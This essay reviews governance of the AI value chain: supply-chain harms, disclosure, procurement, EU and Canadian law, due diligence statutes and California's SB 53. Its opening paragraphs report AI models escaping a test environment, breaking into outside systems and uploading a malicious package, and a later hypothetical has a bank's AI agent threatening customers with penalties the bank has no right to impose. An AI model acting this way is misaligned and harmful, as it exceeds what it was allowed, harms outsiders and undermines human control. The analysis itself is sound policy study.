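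Some failures of control have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to news reports collected for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

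A value chain analysis can explain part of these incidents, none of which amounts to superintelligence. People designed the tests and made the mistake, and outsiders who had not consented suffered the intrusions. But unequal distribution among humans does not explain why the models discounted the evidence. The incidents are also observable, which is Attard-Frost and Widder's standard for what deserves study. Their claim appears in the September 2024 text of the paper, which predates these events by nearly two years.

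In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The same month, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX to freeze AI capabilities at their current level, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*. Neither the proposal nor the lawsuit proves that superintelligence is near, and companies may have commercial reasons to emphasise how powerful their products could become. Attard-Frost and Widder's method is well suited to asking who would set such limits and who would suffer if the limits failed. Testing whether a model would stay under human control requires the kind of research that Attard-Frost and Widder set aside.

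## What governing the whole chain would require

The inventory links harms to actors and resources but does not set out what anyone should do about them. Attard-Frost and Widder make four recommendations at the end of the July 2023 version of their paper. Researchers should study real AI value chains together with the people in them, and develop methods for modelling those chains. Companies and governments should adopt ethical sourcing, and policymakers should write laws and other rules that fairly divide the benefits and the responsibility for preventing harm along the chain.

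In their first recommendation, Attard-Frost and Widder ask researchers not only to do more case studies but also to find out what the actors in a chain need, and then to design and test changes with them. The Nairobi labellers, some of whom wanted to keep their jobs, might have rejected a remedy that simply ended the contract.

To model value chains, Attard-Frost and Widder suggest adapting existing frameworks such as Lim and colleagues' data-value chain. Policymakers want maps of this kind for other reasons too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists supply chain mapping as unfinished work, partly because a court hearing a copyright claim may need to know whether the copying began in the training data, the model's architecture or the user's prompt. Maps could also help catch people who smuggle AI chips. A map made for that purpose would follow processors closely and could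 leave out everyone who labels data, so researchers' choice of method affects whose concerns are included.

Ethical sourcing means obtaining materials, labour and services in ways that take account of their effects on people and the environment. Tools already exist for parts of the chain, such as the Fairwork project's principles for preventing harm to workers. Attard-Frost and Widder want standards bodies, certifiers and purchasing departments to turn these tools into shared requirements. In 2023 they found nothing that directly addressed ethical sourcing in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

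The July 2023 version of the paper also sorted ethical concerns by their distance from a system's technical design. Proximal concerns arise from the activities closest to building and running a system, such as collecting training data or monitoring a model. Distal concerns arise further upstream or downstream, or in the wider economy and environment, and include mining, labour exploitation and the distribution of the gains from AI.

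The terms "proximal" and "distal" describe fairly well what regulators had concentrated on, but they are awkward to apply. Labelling abusive text in Nairobi counts as proximal because it prepares training data, but also as distal because the concern is labour exploitation. The scale also measures distance from the engineers, which fits badly with a theory in which each actor sees the exchange differently. People who live beside a lithium mine, for example, would not consider it distant. The September 2024 version of the paper drops the distinction.

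### Acting upstream

Widder and Wong had proposed more specific tools a few months before the first version appeared. They compare AI companies with Nike, which had answered criticism by pointing to its factories. OpenAI responded to criticism about the Kenyan labellers partly by pointing to a subcontractor. Public pressure eventually made Nike change, and it might make AI companies change too. But shoppers could recognise a Nike shoe and buy another brand, while someone whose insurer sorts claims with a language model probably doesn't know which company made the model.

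Laws against forced labour are one possible tool. The United States bans imports made "wholly or in part" in the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no Uyghur forced labour went into them. Widder and Wong also cite Britain's Modern Slavery Act, but they overstate it by describing it as requiring companies to prevent forced labour in their supply chains. The Act requires large companies to publish a yearly statement, in which they may say that they have taken no steps. Neither law would have done much for the Nairobi labellers, who complained about low pay and traumatic material.

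Disclosure would work through markets. Some investors already screen companies on social and environmental grounds, and Widder and Wong suggest that future rules could make companies' reports compulsory and cover AI supply chains. Public purchasing would use the government's power as a customer. An agency could ask whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether labellers earned an appropriate wage. Legislators can require public agencies to ask these questions, even though private customers may not care about the answers.

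Activists can ask similar questions from outside. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit helps community groups question officials and vendors about who gathered a system's data, with what tools and for what purpose. Ethical licences let developers set conditions that anyone building on their code or models must accept. These licences can restrict what happens downstream, but they do nothing for the people whose labour went into the original code or models.

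### What the Oregon planners could not find out

Gansky studied an unusually determined public customer's attempt to investigate where a supplier's data came from. He read more than 1,500 pages of emails from 2017 to 2020 between planners in the Portland area and Replica, a company that began inside Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs. Replica used phone location data and other sources to simulate how a city's residents travel. The planners hoped that better data would help them make streets safer, and they also wanted to know whether the people whose data Replica used had agreed to it.

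The planners never found out who supplied Replica's data. In September 2018 Replica's representative listed several sources, including phone companies, consumer marketing data and Google, but he later told a broadcaster that Replica had not used Google data. When the planners asked for details, he said non-disclosure agreements prevented him from naming suppliers. Replica sent a document describing how it checked that suppliers obtained consent, but the planners could not verify this themselves without the names. Replica also refused to share its full privacy audit and offered a summary instead.

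The planners did better on accuracy, because they had negotiated a test. They withheld some of their own travel surveys and traffic counts, and Replica's simulation had to match these within agreed margins. If it failed and Replica could not correct it, the planners could end the contract and get their money back. The simulation failed, and Replica proposed changing the criteria. The planners refused, and in July 2020 they moved to terminate the agreement.

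Gansky concludes that trade secrecy, non-disclosure agreements and the complexity of data supply chains fundamentally limit how accountable such tools can be. Complexity would be a problem even if the vendor were willing to share information, because developers often use models to select the training data for other models, and one secretive supplier can hide everything further upstream.

The legal limits seem less permanent than the technical ones. A legislature could forbid companies that sell to governments from signing agreements that conceal where personal data came from. Without such a law, the planners could enforce only what they could measure. They could check the simulation against their own traffic counts, but they had no records of whether thousands of strangers had consented.

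### Why more documents may not discipline suppliers

Widder and Wong acknowledge an objection from Gansky and Sean McDonald, who criticise "metadata maximalism", the hope that enough documentation about a system's origins will lead customers to reward good suppliers and punish bad ones. For that to happen, the supplier has to disclose something useful, and the customer has to understand it and be willing to switch suppliers.

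Suppliers often fail to disclose anything useful. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 FactSheets, 23-question forms that AI vendors complete for American state and local governments. Twenty-two of the forms received the lowest of three possible scores for their answers about training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

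Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for, and several saw the forms as a chance to advertise. Some customers wanted little more than an explanation of the product's purpose. One official told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works." Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms can help start a conversation, since an agency can follow up on a vague answer. They studied voluntary disclosure, much of it public, so their results are weaker evidence against confidential reports that a regulator demands and checks.

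Customers also have trouble acting on what they learn. City employees quoted in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) said many vendors refused to supply basic information, such as accuracy figures for different demographic groups. One employee turned down a purchase after a vendor called its performance data "proprietary", but rejecting a system is much harder once a city has signed a contract.

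In chipmaking, even the vendor may not know the answer. Participants in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) said that poor traceability in the industry hides pollution and dangers to workers' health. Technology companies may announce net-zero targets while knowing little about the mines and factories that supply them.

### What European and Canadian law left out

A law can compel answers that a customer cannot get by asking. In 2023 Attard-Frost and Widder criticised the proposed laws for covering too little of the chain. The European Union's draft AI Act covered suppliers of software, models, data and network services, but largely left out labour exploitation and the sourcing and environmental effects of hardware. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered even fewer actors and activities.

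The EU's 2024 AI Act meets part of this criticism. Article 25 sets out responsibilities "along the AI value chain". If a recruitment agency buys a general text-sorting system and adapts it to rank job applicants, which the Act classes as a high-risk use, the agency takes on the duties of the system's provider. The original provider must give the agency the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and help they will give. However, the article exempts many free and open-source components and protects trade secrets, which were one of Replica's reasons for withholding information.

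The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, though it exempts some open-source models. Developers must give this information to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. The documentation does not have to cover water, minerals or labellers' working conditions, so the complaint about hardware still largely holds. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

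Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished business. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada was left with narrower rules, such as a 2023 act on forced and child labour in supply chains and a directive on automated decisions by federal departments. Attard-Frost and Widder had already criticised the directive for failing to address most distal concerns.

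### Which AI companies due diligence laws reach

Laws on supply chain due diligence come closer to ethical sourcing. They generally require large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, act on what they find and report on it. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, followed up Widder and Wong's suggestion by working out which of these laws apply to AI companies.

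| Law | Main test for a foreign company | Microsoft and Google | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | More than €450 million in EU turnover (original threshold) | Covered | Probably covered soon |
| German supply chain act | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Covered | Not covered |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | A fixed place of business in Norway and a minimum size | Covered | Not covered |
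| California Transparency in Supply Chains Act | A retailer or manufacturer with over $100 million in receipts | Covered for physical goods only | Not covered |

The EU directive has the widest scope, because it covers services as well as goods and extends to raw material extraction. But in December 2025, EU legislators agreed to raise the threshold for foreign companies to €1.5 billion in EU sales and to delay compliance until July 2029. Microsoft and Google remain far above that threshold. Johnston puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $10 billion in June 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed to make roughly a sixth of its sales in the EU to pass the threshold.

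A law can also reach an AI company through its customers. Employees of the German insurer Allianz use a version of ChatGPT in their daily work. If a court decided that this tool was necessary for Allianz's services, German law would require Allianz to examine risks in OpenAI's supply chain.

Johnston still finds serious gaps. The United States has no comprehensive due diligence law, and its bans on forced-labour imports cover goods, not services such as data labelling. Where a law's coverage depends on a company's staff or offices, it excludes companies that sell mainly online. Existing laws also offer little to people harmed by AI downstream. Sometimes it is unclear who must report. If Microsoft leases a data centre to OpenAI, each company might leave reporting on the chips to the other, much as the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews left harms to the next team.

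Stricter laws could harm the workers they are meant to protect. Johnston warns that they might eliminate some relatively well-paid jobs in poorer countries. If companies stopped using people to sort harmful material, more of it might also reach users. Requiring companies to try to improve conditions before ending a contract would reduce both risks.

### A few developers or the whole chain

Legislators could instead concentrate on the few companies that train the most powerful models. California did so in September 2025 with SB 53. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must publish a report with each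 new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

There is a good case for this approach. A regulator can watch a handful of companies more closely than thousands. These companies choose how to train their models, and they can test them before release and withdraw any that run on their own servers. They can also afford compliance staff, unlike most open-source volunteers. And when the law makes one company responsible for a task, that company cannot easily claim that the task belonged to someone else.

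But SB 53 does not regulate mining, labellers' wages or electricity use. A developer could obey it in full while hiring a contractor whose workers earn less than $2 an hour. The law would also do little for a job applicant whom the recruitment agency's adapted system unfairly rejected.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) would spread duties more widely. Their paper, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, covers AI agents, which choose how to reach a user's goal and can act without asking for approval. They argue that nobody in the supply chain knows all the risks. They would allocate responsibility by each actor's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", but the business using the agent would remain primarily responsible.

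Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to reduce overdue loans, and the agent threatens customers with penalties the bank has no right to impose. The bank chose the goal, another company connected the agent to the customers' contact details, and the model's developer may have known from testing that the model sometimes broke rules to reach a goal. Each could have prevented the threats in a different way, so each would have a different duty.

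Britain's financial rules already reach suppliers in two ways. Financial firms that outsource work must ensure that suppliers disclose important developments and allow regulators access, which has encouraged suppliers to offer contracts with suitable terms. The Treasury can also designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system, which brings that supplier under direct supervision. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and different countries' rules may conflict. Companies also have a reason to avoid careful monitoring, since it creates evidence that they knew about a problem.

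Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research. This is a reason to scrutinize the decision to leave customers with primary responsibility, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Reed and colleagues themselves argue that customers often cannot understand or control the risks.

Legislators can decide separately who has a duty and which harms it covers, so a law that regulates only a few companies can still cover the whole chain. The EU's due diligence directive applies only to large companies but requires them to look into mines and subcontractors. For labour and environmental harms, this approach seems the most practical, because a large customer can influence prices and conditions and is easier for a regulator to find than a supplier's supplier. Reed and colleagues' approach is better suited to harms that arise in use, where a bank or hospital may know things the developer does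 not.
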